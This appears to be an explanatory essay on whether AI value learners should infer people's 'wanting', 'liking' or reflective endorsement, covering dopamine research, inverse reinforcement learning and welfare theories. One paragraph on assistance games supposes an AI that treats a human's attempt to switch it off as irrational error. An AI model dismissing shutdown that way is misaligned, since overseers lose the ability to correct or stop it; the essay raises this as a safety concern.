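# Wanting, liking or endorsing: which human quantity a value learner should target

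## Three things that come apart: wanting, liking and endorsing

People usually enjoy what they pursue and approve of it on reflection, but not always. For example, someone might open a short-video app after dinner and still be scrolling at one in the morning. The first clips were funny, but hardly any in the past hour have been enjoyable. The person still feels a strong pull towards the next clip, despite having sincerely thought more than once that it would be better to stop and go to sleep.

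The divergence between wanting, liking and endorsing matters to anyone building a value learner, an AI system that infers what people value from data about them and uses the result as its objective. Engineers usually express such an objective as a reward function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. The system then acts to maximise its total reward over time. Nobody knows how to write by hand a reward function that covers what people care about, so the learner estimates one from evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the evidence is behaviour, and the system searches for the reward function that best explains it. In preference-based training, people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Chatbot developers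 rely heavily on this method.

Both procedures produce a number, but neither determines what that number represents. IRL applied to the scroller's viewing record would assign a high reward to watching one more clip, because the person chose to do so a couple of hundred times. Ratings collected clip by clip would lead to a low reward, and the person's answer to a question the next morning might well lead to a negative one. All three are genuine data about the same evening. The designer therefore has to choose a target, meaning the human quantity that the inferred reward should represent. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has framed this choice as one about which of our several kinds of values an AI system should promote.

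### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who since the late 1980s have been distinguishing two processes that people usually talk about as one. They put "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the technical senses. In *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, Berridge and Aldridge (2008) describe the quotation marks as a caveat, because the process they call "wanting" need not involve a conscious goal.

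"Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull that a reward exerts when a person encounters it or a cue for it. Brain systems that use the chemical messenger dopamine produce this pull, chiefly through nerve fibres that run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and other parts of the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. The pull comes in pulses. When a phone buzzes with an app's notification, or the app's icon catches the eye, the app is harder to resist for some seconds. Cognitive wanting is desire in the everyday sense, for a goal that a person can state and believes is worth having. The two normally occur together, and "wanting" then makes a goal the person already has feel more urgent. But Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, point out that "wanting" can also work against a cognitive desire or arise without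 one.

"Liking" is the hedonic reaction to a reward at the moment of receiving it, whether or not that reaction is conscious. Liking, without the quotation marks, is the pleasure felt when the reaction becomes conscious.

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of a desire or an outcome after considering it. This definition deliberately leaves each theory to specify the conditions for that consideration, such as how well informed and calm the person is and how long they have. Some philosophers define endorsement in terms of second-order desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Endorsement differs from cognitive wanting because people can pursue an explicit goal, such as revenge, that they would disown if they thought it over.

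Economists and psychologists have a parallel set of terms. In 1997 Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin divided utility into four kinds. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in choice, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels as it happens. Predicted utility is how much a person expects to like the outcome, and remembered utility is how good it seems in retrospect. Berridge and Aldridge match "liking" with experienced utility, although felt pleasure would be the stricter match, and treat "wanting" as one of several components of decision utility. None of the four kinds covers reflective endorsement. The scroller who wishes to stop is judging the evening, and may base that judgment on tomorrow's work or an idea of how to live as much as on predicted or remembered pleasure.

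Berridge and Aldridge use these terms to separate two failures that look alike from outside. In the first, a person chooses something they expect to like and is disappointed. Their predicted utility was wrong, and they chose in line with it. In the second, a person chooses something they correctly expect not to enjoy much, because its decision utility has risen above its predicted utility. Berridge and Aldridge call only the second irrational. The scroller could be in either situation. Better information would help someone who believes each time that the next clip will be good, but not someone who knows it will be dull and watches it anyway.

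### The evidence that "wanting" and "liking" are separate

In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Berridge and Robinson, thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Drugs that blocked it made animals stop working for food, and the natural interpretation was that food had stopped tasting good. But tests of how much an animal eats, works or chooses all require it to go and get something, so they cannot distinguish a loss of motivation from a loss of pleasure (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*).

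The taste-reactivity test measures responses to a taste that the subject does nothing to obtain. Jacob Steiner described its basis in human infants in the early 1970s. A sweet taste makes them move their tongues rhythmically and lick their lips, while a bitter taste makes them gape and shake their heads. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren adapted the test for rats by running a fine tube into the mouth, through which the experimenter delivers the taste. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) reports a recent version that infused one millilitre of weak sugar solution over a minute, filmed the rat's face and paws using a mirror underneath, and scored the tongue protrusions and paw licks that go with "liking".

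Berridge, Robinson and a colleague first used the test on dopamine expecting to confirm the pleasure theory. They injected rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons, and the rats lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that the rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but showed normal "liking" reactions when sugar solution reached their mouths. Two further results are evidence that these reactions were more than leftover reflexes. The same rats learned to gape in disgust at the sweet taste after the experimenters paired it with illness. And a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their "liking" of another sweet taste.

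Raising dopamine can increase "wanting" without increasing "liking". When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated rats' lateral hypothalamus, which activates this dopamine system, the rats ate over four times as much food. Their "liking" reactions to sugar did not increase; if anything, Castro and colleagues note, they showed more disgust. Cindy Wyvell's experiments, which Berridge and Aldridge describe in detail, isolate the effect of a cue more precisely. Wyvell trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, in separate sessions, paired a light or sound with free sugar. During the test, the rats received no sugar, so only expectation kept them pressing, and the cue occasionally came on for thirty seconds. Injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which releases dopamine there, quadrupled the burst of pressing during the cue but did not change the steady pressing between cues. In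 a companion test, amphetamine never increased the rats' "liking" reactions to real sugar.

Dopamine changes pursuit without changing pleasure, but opioid drugs can increase both when injected into certain "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat's brain. Tiny injections there double or triple "liking" reactions and make the rats eat about three times as much.

Some findings in rats do link dopamine to pleasure. Dopamine blockers shorten the bursts in which rats lick at a sugar spout, as diluting the sugar does, so *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* treats the effect as a possible sign of blunted pleasure. Castro and colleagues answer that licking at a spout is voluntary, so it also reflects motivation. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the facial test is the cleaner measure, which is part of what is in dispute. *Dopamine activity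 encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025) reports that sugar in the mouth releases less dopamine once a rat has learned to associate it with illness. Dopamine release can therefore track a change in how good a taste is, but it need not cause that change, since rats with almost no dopamine learn the same aversion.

A rival account of dopamine's role in motivation is that it affects how much effort an animal spends more than how attractive the animal finds the goal. *Putting desire on a budget* cites work by John Salamone in which altering dopamine changed how hard rats would work for food but not which foods they preferred when food was free. On both accounts, how hard an animal works for something is a poor guide to how much the animal likes it, so the difference between them matters less for a value learner than it might seem.

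### Dopamine and pleasure in people

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so it offers a rough test. Robinson and Berridge review studies in which patients who had become apathetic about food and much else still gave normal pleasure ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. *When the Scale Drops* (2026) reports an experiment in which patients responded to food with appetite less often than healthy people did, although both groups ranked the foods in the same way. However, *A Multisensory Deficit in the Perception of Pleasantness in Parkinson's Disease* describes patients who find pleasant odours less pleasant and unpleasant ones less unpleasant, and puts the prevalence of anhedonia, the inability to feel enjoyment, at up to 46%. Loss of smell is a common symptom of the disease and may account for the odour results, but it hardly explains a deficit in other senses.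 Parkinson's disease also damages more than dopamine neurons, so these findings are limited evidence either way.

Experiments that suppress dopamine in people without the disease give cleaner evidence. Berridge and Robinson cite studies in which suppression reduced people's desire to take more cocaine or amphetamine but did not change how pleasurable they rated the drug. Raising dopamine does not seem to improve mood either. In *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (2012) gave healthy volunteers two doses of L-DOPA, which the brain converts to dopamine, and neither changed positive mood.

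The closest human copy of the rat work is by Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*. They gave 131 healthy volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. The volunteers then squeezed a handgrip to earn chocolate milk or gentle strokes on the forearm, and electrodes on the face recorded the activity of the muscles used for smiling and frowning. Both drugs reduced the effort people made for milk, by about 7 and 8 per cent relative to placebo. Only the opioid blocker disturbed the normal link between enjoying a reward and smiling when it arrived, as the rat work would predict, but that effect did not survive correction for multiple comparisons. Neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards, so the reduced wanting measured by grip effort did not appear in their own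 reports.

Other human results suggest that the roles of the two chemicals overlap. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* found that an opioid blocker lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted everyday objects such as batteries and candles. Ferreri and colleagues, whose experiment appears in the review *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, found that people's pleasure in music rose with a drug that raises dopamine and fell with one that blocks it. The music result is the most awkward for the theory, because people enjoy music largely by anticipating what comes next, and they enjoy much of what they care about in the same way.

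*Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour* (Osugo, Wall and colleagues, 2025) is weak evidence about pleasure in either direction, though it looks at first like another exception. It lists impaired hedonic experience among the consequences of blocking dopamine receptors in healthy volunteers for seven days. The total score on its symptom scale rose by 4.6 points, but the increase came from flatter emotional expression and sparser speech. The subscales for loss of pleasure and loss of motivation did not change significantly, and the total rose most in those who developed the most Parkinson-like stiffness. The arm of the trial in which dopamine receptors were blocked also had only about 25 people.

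The most vivid cases of wanting without liking come from patients with electrodes implanted in their brains, but these cases are also among the least secure. In the 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath treated a man known as B-19, who voraciously pressed a button that stimulated his own brain and protested when the staff took it away. Berridge and Aldridge argue that the stimulation made him "want" to press again without giving him pleasure, and point out that Heath never quotes him calling it pleasant. But Heath's own description does mention "feelings of pleasure", and nobody can now ask B-19 what he felt. A woman in the 1980s who stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, fits the argument better because her doctors recorded thirst, anxiety and erotic feelings, but no distinct pleasure.

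The evidence that wanting and liking are separate processes is strong for sweet tastes in rats and decent for food and drugs in people. It is weaker for music, and the distinction is largely untested for most of the rest of human life. It also does not follow that a learner could simply measure wanting from dopamine and liking from opioids.

### How far a rat's face can stand for human pleasure

The brainstem alone can produce the facial movements. Rats still lick at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones after surgeons disconnect the forebrain, which suggests a reflex. But hunger no longer strengthens these rats' reaction to sugar, and they cannot learn a taste aversion. In intact rats, the same salt solution normally produces disgust but produces "liking" when the body is short of salt. Tastes as different as sugar and dilute salt can also produce the same "liking" pattern. Castro and colleagues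 seem right to conclude that the face follows the hedonic impact of a taste and not merely its chemistry.

Researchers disagree about whether the rat feels anything. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on fear circuits in rats, now holds that emotions are conscious feelings, that verbal report is the only reliable evidence for them, and that science cannot determine what animals feel. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that dogs don't feel anger because they lack the concepts from which people construct it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) replies that we have no scientific certainty about other adults' feelings either, so demanding it only for animals is a double standard. He adds that people often construct their reports of their own emotions after the fact.

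One experiment Berridge relies on shows how people might have a reaction without feeling it. Thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces flashed too briefly to notice. Their reported mood did not change, but those who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered more money for it, while those who had seen angry faces poured, drank and offered less. Effects of subliminal images have a mixed replication record, so I would not rely much on this study alone.

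A value learner's designer can accept LeDoux's caution without losing the main result. Rats' facial reactions support the claim that mammals have a process that evaluates rewards on receipt and does not depend on dopamine, but they do not support claims about felt pleasure. Evidence about felt pleasure has to come from people who rate what they taste or take. Those ratings, with all the exceptions above, are also what extends the distinction to humans, whose values a value learner would be learning. Facial reactions are a less reliable measure in humans. *Measuring anhedonia* observes that people learn to control and mimic their reactions to food as they grow up, so video of an adult eating would capture manners as well as enjoyment.

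### Why choice is a mixture

Choices do not measure "wanting" alone. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) assumes that three learned processes run in parallel in the same brain. One is "wanting", the pull triggered by a cue. Another is habit, a response that a situation sets off because it has done so many times before, whatever the result is now worth. The third is expectation based on a mental model of the world, which covers both the pleasure a person foresees and the plans they make deliberately.

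The cue-triggered part also varies from one moment to the next without any new learning. Zhang and colleagues represent the body's current state by a positive number, κ. If the state is the same as when the person learned about the reward, κ equals 1 and the cue pulls exactly as hard as its learned value. Hunger or a stimulant drug raises κ above 1 and a full stomach lowers it below, and in the ordinary case the model simply multiplies:

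pull of the cue = κ × learned value

Multiplying a cue's learned value by a positive κ cannot make a repellent cue attractive, but a change in bodily state can. A rat deprived of salt for the first time will immediately seek out a cue for a salt solution that used to disgust it. To model such reversals, Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ to the learned value instead. They model sensitisation, a lasting increase in the "wanting" response after repeated drug use, as another way of raising κ.

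Wyvell's rats show how this affects inference from behaviour. Suppose an IRL system had only the record of lever presses from an amphetamine session. If it assumed that sugar had one fixed value to the rat, it would infer a value between those implied by the steady pressing and the bursts, which would fit neither. If it let the value vary, it would infer that sugar became far more valuable to the rat for thirty seconds at a time. But the bursts came from stronger "wanting" while the light was on. Amphetamine had not changed the rats' "liking", and Berridge and Aldridge think it unlikely that their expectations rose and fell with the light either.

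The scroller's log also shows the same entry for each extra clip, whatever led them to watch it. They may have responded to a red notification dot, or swiped out of a nightly habit formed over a year. They may have hoped the next clip would be funny, or decided to stay up until a friend replied. Revealed preference, the preference an observer infers from choices, combines these influences in unknown proportions.

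The other quantities have proxies with faults of their own.

| Quantity | Usual proxy | What contaminates the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| "Wanting" | Clicks, approach or effort, ideally the rise when a cue appears | Habit, expected pleasure, deliberate plans, the cost of the effort |
| Cognitive wanting | Stated goals and intentions | What people think they ought to want; explanations made up afterwards |
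| "Liking" | Facial reactions on receipt | Reflexes; drugs that affect movement; in adults, learned control of the face |
| Felt pleasure | Ratings in the moment | Mood beforehand; the act of attending to the feeling; faulty memory if the question comes late |
| Reflective endorsement | Answers after time to consider | The wording, the company, missing information, the state the person is in when asked |

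Researchers at least have established methods for measuring felt pleasure. In *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs*, Williams and Rhodes (2023) advise asking people how they feel during an activity, because people are notoriously inaccurate about how they felt earlier. They also advise taking a baseline, since someone who reports feeling gloomy during exercise may have been gloomy before it. Heart rate, facial electrodes and brain scans avoid the biases of self-report, but they cannot measure pleasure directly if pleasure is by definition something felt.

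There is no test for endorsement comparable to the taste-reactivity test for liking, and none of the dopamine experiments measured endorsement. A designer can ask the scroller whether they endorse their scrolling, but the scroller may give different answers at one in the morning, after eight hours' sleep, and after a week without the phone. The designer has to decide which answer counts as part of choosing the target.

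## The case for targeting what people choose

Choice data let a designer put off deciding whether the scroller judges better at one in the morning or after eight hours' sleep. The scroller has already left a record of what they did with every minute of the evening, and a learner can use all of it.

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. If a shopper could have had tea or coffee and took tea, an economist says the shopper revealed a preference for tea. Suppose the shopper's choices are consistent, so that someone who takes tea over coffee and coffee over cocoa also takes tea over cocoa. The economist can then give each option a number, its utility, such that the shopper always takes the available option with the highest number.

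The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe two ways to justify using these numbers to judge whether people are better off. The first is that people have objectives of their own, and their choices are evidence of them. The second is that choice is itself the standard, so the shopper should get tea because they would choose it, whatever their reasons. A value learner could follow either approach, but the arguments for them differ.

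The best-known proposal in AI follows the first. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes three principles for designing AI systems. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell defines these preferences as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible futures, each with a probability. The target therefore includes much more than the scroller's desire for one more clip. The swipe is evidence about which evening, and ultimately which life, the scroller would prefer.

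### Why behaviour is good evidence

Behaviour gives a learner a great deal of evidence. Russell counts inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures as behaviour, along with choices. How people arrange a room, for example, is a clue to what they don't want broken. On this definition, the scroller's complaint the next morning is behaviour too. A learner built on Russell's principles could therefore treat stated preferences as further evidence of what the scroller prefers, and weigh them against the three hours of viewing.

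Choices are also harder to fake than survey answers. People can say they love opera without giving anything up, but buying a ticket takes money and an evening. This advantage shrinks as people give up less to make a choice, and it is smallest for the data that technology companies have most of, such as swipes, which take a fraction of a second and commit the user to almost nothing.

People's behaviour can express preferences that they could not put into words. Russell traces IRL to a walk to the supermarket in Berkeley in the late 1990s. He and his colleagues wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one, but they did not know what reward to give it. As he walked, Russell noticed that he was lifting his feet higher and planting them less stiffly where small earthquakes had left the paving uneven. His gait balanced effort, speed and the risk of a fall at rates he could not have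 stated. It occurred to him that the team had the problem backwards, because they already had the insects' behaviour and needed to work out the reward from it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later essay by Russell, applies the same idea to human values in general, arguing that machines have to be able to respond to what people value even when people cannot articulate it.

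Economists can elicit some of these trade-offs by offering people choices directly. Russell's examples include a car designer who varies the paint, seating and boot size, and an oncologist who needs to know how a patient weighs mobility against life expectancy before recommending an amputation. But this works well only when the value of each option is obvious to people when they choose. Nobody can directly compare two future lives, so Russell thinks machines will need to learn from behaviour over time.

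Even unlimited observation of people's choices would not reveal all their values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. The same is true of people's values about new technologies and unprecedented catastrophes, where a powerful system would most need to get those values right. He suggests that a learner could infer such values from those it has already observed, since a person who protects their health presumably doesn't want scorpions near the bed. That seems right for the scorpion, but it requires the learner to know why people make their choices, which a ranking of options does not include.

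### From choices to a reward function

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. Many always do, including one that gives every outcome a reward of zero, which makes all behaviour equally good. Real people also do not behave optimally. A shopper who takes tea most mornings and coffee on the rest is not reliably maximising any fixed reward that ranks one above the other.

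Most later work therefore assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. According to Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common rule of this kind in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, also known as the softmax rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and R(a) is the reward from that option. If the option has lasting consequences, R(a) is the expected total reward. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so one gets the probabilities by computing exp(βR) for every available option and dividing each result by their sum.

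The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. At values in between, the person sometimes picks a worse option, but less often when the difference in reward is larger.

With two options, dividing one probability by the other removes the sum, and taking logarithms gives the difference in reward:

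R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) × ln(P(A)/P(B))

Suppose the shopper takes tea on 73 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other 27. With β = 1, the difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. If the shopper had taken each drink half the time, the difference would have been zero.

A learner usually reaches this answer by maximum likelihood. It tries out a reward function, works out how probable the softmax rule would have made the whole record of choices, and adjusts the function until that probability is as high as possible. Because the probabilities of separate choices multiply together, it is easier to add up their logarithms:

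log-likelihood = ln P(a₁) + ln P(a₂) + … + ln P(aₙ)

For the shopper's hundred mornings, a reward difference of 0 gives a log-likelihood of −69.3, a difference of 1 gives −58.3 and a difference of 2 gives −66.7. The peak is just below 1, as the formula says. If the learner had assumed β = 2, it would have put the difference at a half, because the choices only fix the product of β and the reward difference. (Separating people's rewards from their errors turns out to be a much deeper problem than this.)

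Practical problems have too many options for the learner to give each its own number, so it needs to describe them by their features. Pieter Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated an expert, such as a driver, as maximising a weighted sum of known features, because it is hard to write down how a driver should trade them off. A learner can also fit such weights with the softmax rule. If it watches someone choose flats and finds that each extra minute of commuting lowers the reward by 0.04 and each extra pound of monthly rent lowers it by 0.01, it can conclude that this person would pay about £4 a month to save a minute of commuting. The unknown β cancels out of the ratio of the two weights, and the person may never have thought about the trade-off in these terms.

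The weights also remain useful when the options change. A system that had learned them could rank flats in a new city, while one that only copied the person's past decisions would be of no use there. Ng and Russell gave this reason for learning a reward function, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes them calling the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

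Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several justifications for the softmax rule. For example, it has maximum entropy, meaning that it makes the fewest assumptions beyond certain facts about the observed behaviour, and it can describe an agent that must spend energy to find out which option is best. But they object that human errors are not random noise around the best choice. People are swayed by how a question is framed and by irrelevant numbers they have just seen, and they misjudge very high and very low probabilities.

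Russell illustrates the problem with chess. A player who loses has made a move that led to a forced loss, so a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player preferred to lose. Softmax does not fully solve the problem, because it treats serious errors as rare, and a move that loses the game can be the one most players would make if the refutation lies too far ahead for them to see. Russell concludes that the machine must take account of how people actually think. In *Human Compatible* he compares assuming that humans are rational to an engineer assuming that a beam is perfectly rigid, and adds that the assumption about humans is probably much worse, since they are not even close to rational.

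The fitted number estimates decision utility, but it is easy to misread because "reward" has another meaning in psychology. De Font-Reaulx imagines Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine only because she wants to avoid the flu. An IRL system might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. He argues that, strictly speaking, IRL recovers people's preferences and not the more basic evaluation of experiences that helped produce them. This is a defect for someone who wants to target enjoyment, but it is roughly what a defender of targeting choice wants.

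### The case against overruling people

The arguments so far support using choices as evidence, and a designer who wanted to target enjoyment or endorsement could accept most of them. The argument for making choice the target itself is about authority. A woman might spend her only free weekend at a dying aunt's bedside, although she expects to hate every hour and could go to the coast instead. A learner that targeted enjoyment would have reason to steer her towards the coast. One that targeted endorsement would leave her alone only if she passed whatever test of reflection its designer had set, while one that targeted choice would help her book the train to her aunt's.

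This matters more as a system serves more people. Critics have asked Russell what gives a well-off Western scientist the right to decide which values go into a machine. In a passage that Nathan Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell answers that putting values in is the mistake he wants to avoid. He says the machine should learn to predict which life each person would prefer, using billions of separate models if necessary. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar complaint about other economists. Once economists separate the utility that explains choice from a "true" utility that measures well-being, they have to make paternalistic judgements or find some other measure of well-being, and Bernheim and Rangel doubt that anyone has a satisfactory one.

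There is also a safety argument for targeting choices. Russell and his colleagues study assistance games, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what it is. They have shown that such a robot never has a reason to stop the human from switching it off, and often has a reason to allow it, because the human's decision is evidence that the robot was about to do something unwanted. This incentive weakens if the robot believes that the human chooses irrationally. A learner with its own theory of what is good for people could dismiss an attempt to switch it off as human error. Teaching a system to discount people's choices therefore weakens its incentive to allow shutdown, even when the discounting is justified.

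Choice is a more neutral target than the alternatives, but only relative to the options people are given, and the designer still decides what those are. If a company never offered an app that stopped at midnight, its viewing records cannot show that someone would have preferred one.

### Whether getting what one wants is good for a person

Some defenders would also argue that respecting people's choices makes their lives go better. They can draw on the desire-fulfilment theory of well-being, which Chris Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. In its simplest form, the theory holds that getting what they want is good in itself for people, and most of its adherents add that stronger desires count for more. Heathwood thinks its most important motivation is Peter Railton's idea that nothing can be good for a person if it would not appeal to them at all. On this theory, if choices reveal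 desires, a learner that satisfies revealed preferences will benefit people.

The difficulty is that "desire" has two meanings. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood calls the first behavioural desire, a disposition to try to get something. In this sense, people desire whatever they voluntarily do, and the strength of a desire depends on what they would choose. In the second sense, people desire what genuinely attracts them, meaning that it appeals to them, they feel some enthusiasm for it and they tend to view the prospect with pleasure. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who is longing for a country walk when a depressed acquaintance sends him a note. Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart. He wanted to make the visit in the behavioural sense, since he chose it, but only the walk attracted him.

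Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to well-being. One of his cases is Warren Quinn's Radio Man, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees to be off, though doing so has no appeal for him. An IRL system that watched him would assign a high reward to radios being on, yet it is hard to believe that having them on would do him any good. Another case is Derek Parfit's addict, who wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for a drug and has an ample supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If behavioural desires counted, making this person an addict would benefit them every morning. Heathwood's restriction avoids that conclusion as long as the drug has no appeal. If it does appeal, and has no bad side effects, Heathwood accepts that the addict benefits even if they wish they were not addicted, so on his theory, not endorsing a desire doesn't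 cancel the benefit of satisfying it.

One objection is that the restriction leaves out too much, because a being that plays chess to win but feels no enthusiasm for anything still seems better off winning. Heathwood thinks that people who agree are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things. A being that did not care about the result would win as the computer Deep Blue did, and get nothing out of it. Deep Blue is a useful test case for a value learner, because IRL could fit a reward function to its moves as easily as to a person's. A reward function can therefore explain an agent's behaviour even if nothing is good or bad for the agent.

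Heathwood's restriction abandons choice as the target. He says that people's choices can differ from what attracts them, which makes attraction harder to measure, and that ease of measurement is no sign that a theory of welfare is true. It is less clear whether he also abandons "wanting" in Berridge and Robinson's sense. He describes a smoker who spends a month resisting intense cravings. The smoker always does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, but Heathwood counts it as a bad month because the smoker wants cigarettes "badly, with gusto" and goes without. Such a craving looks very much like "wanting" that has become conscious.

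But "wanting" need not be conscious, and it can pull people towards things that don't appeal to them. Heathwood also suggests, though his argument doesn't depend on it, that being genuinely attracted to something while believing it is happening amounts to taking pleasure in it. If so, the scroller is not genuinely attracted to the current clip, because they know it is playing and do not enjoy it. The next clip may still attract them until it starts. Heathwood's target thus overlaps with "wanting" before a reward arrives and with felt pleasure afterwards. A designer who adopted it would need to know how people feel about what they choose, which the viewing log does not record.

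Defenders of choice can't appeal to well-being here, but another of Heathwood's cases suggests that they may not need to. You and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you are full so that your friend will take it, and you never regret the lie, although you crave the slice all evening. Heathwood concludes that you acted against your own interest, which seems correct. An AI assistant that maximised your well-being would save the slice for you, while one that followed your choice would give it to your friend, as you wanted. People care about much besides their own welfare, so an assistant that overrode their generosity for their own good would serve them badly. The preferences over complete futures that Russell describes include all of these concerns.

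### Which choices to discard

Bernheim and Rangel defend choice without any theory of desire. They write that choices arguably provide guidance "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". But they then have to decide what to do when choices conflict. For example, at six in the evening the scroller sets a midnight limit on the app, and at midnight the scroller overrides it.

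Bernheim and Rangel start by separating the thing chosen from the circumstances of choosing. Hunger counts as part of the thing chosen, since a meal is a different experience for a hungry person. The time of the choice, the default setting and the order of the options count as circumstances. To draw the line, they imagine handing the decision to somebody else. If a planner has to give you a red or a green car, the colour means the same whoever picks it, so the planner can learn from what you would have picked. But if you choose a clip at midnight, "chosen by you at midnight" cannot be a feature of the clip, because it would stop being true if the planner chose instead.

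They then replace revealed preference with a stricter relation. Roughly, x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. Under weak assumptions, this relation has no cycles, so it can't rank x above y, y above z and z above x. No other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. It also agrees with standard economics when people are consistent, and nearly agrees when they are nearly consistent. But it can't rank sleep against the clip for the scroller, who sometimes picks one and sometimes the other.

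To resolve such cases, Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices made when a person misperceived the available options. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes killed because they look left before stepping into the road, and nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel look for evidence of misperception outside the choice itself. Suppose someone picks one thing after hearing a description and another after partly reading it. If it turns out that the room was too dark to read well, the first choice is the better guide. For addiction, they cite evidence that repeated drug use damages a brain system that forecasts rewards from cues. They would therefore set aside choices made in the presence of drug cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance.

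This differs from ordinary paternalism because evidence other than choices can disqualify some of a person's choices but cannot replace them with an expert's opinion, unless almost all of the person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia. A learner that followed the rule could hold the scroller to a limit the scroller had set, but could not impose one the scroller would never choose under good conditions.

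The obvious reply is that deciding which choices to discard requires a standard other than choice. In IRL terms, discarding a choice means dropping its term from the log-likelihood. Every term is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so dropping terms can only improve the fit, and dropping all of them would make it perfect. The learner can't work out from the fit which choices to keep. Yet the decision can reverse the result. Suppose that the scroller chooses between another clip and sleep a hundred times at midnight and, by setting or not setting the limit, a hundred times at six in the evening. With β = 1:

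| Choices kept | How often the scroller picks the clip | Inferred reward of clip minus sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight only | 90 of 100 | +2.2 |
| Early evening only | 27 of 100 | −1.0 |
| Both | 117 of 200 | +0.3 |

Bernheim and Rangel concede much of this. They consider asking the person which of the two choices should count, and find that it doesn't work. Someone who is asked in advance to pick between their midnight choice and their early-evening choice is again choosing at a distance from the temptation, so we can't tell from their answer whether distance improves judgement or makes people forget how much they enjoy the thing. They state outright that patterns of choice cannot resolve that controversy.

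The damage the reply does depends on the kind of malfunction. The pedestrians' case adds only the standard that people should know what their options are, which almost anyone can accept, whatever they think a good life is. Addiction is a harder case. Bernheim and Rangel treat it as a failure to process information, but on Berridge and Robinson's account a drug user may know exactly what the drug will do and feel the pull anyway. Cindy Wyvell's rats pressed harder for sugar when the cue came on, although their expectations had probably not changed. Anyone who calls such a pull a malfunction has to say what it should have matched, and the natural candidates are the pleasure the person expects and the life the person endorses. In a footnote, Bernheim and Rangel add that economists should also consider impairments that keep people from carrying out "desired courses of action", but their framework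 does not specify which of a person's conflicting desires that phrase refers to.

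## The case for targeting what people enjoy

People's choices don't always reflect how good or bad an outcome is to live through. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) illustrate this in *Back to Bentham?* with a man who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. An IRL system learning only from his choices would give both toasters the same reward, however many breakfasts it observed, even though his gasps are evidence that one of them hurts him.

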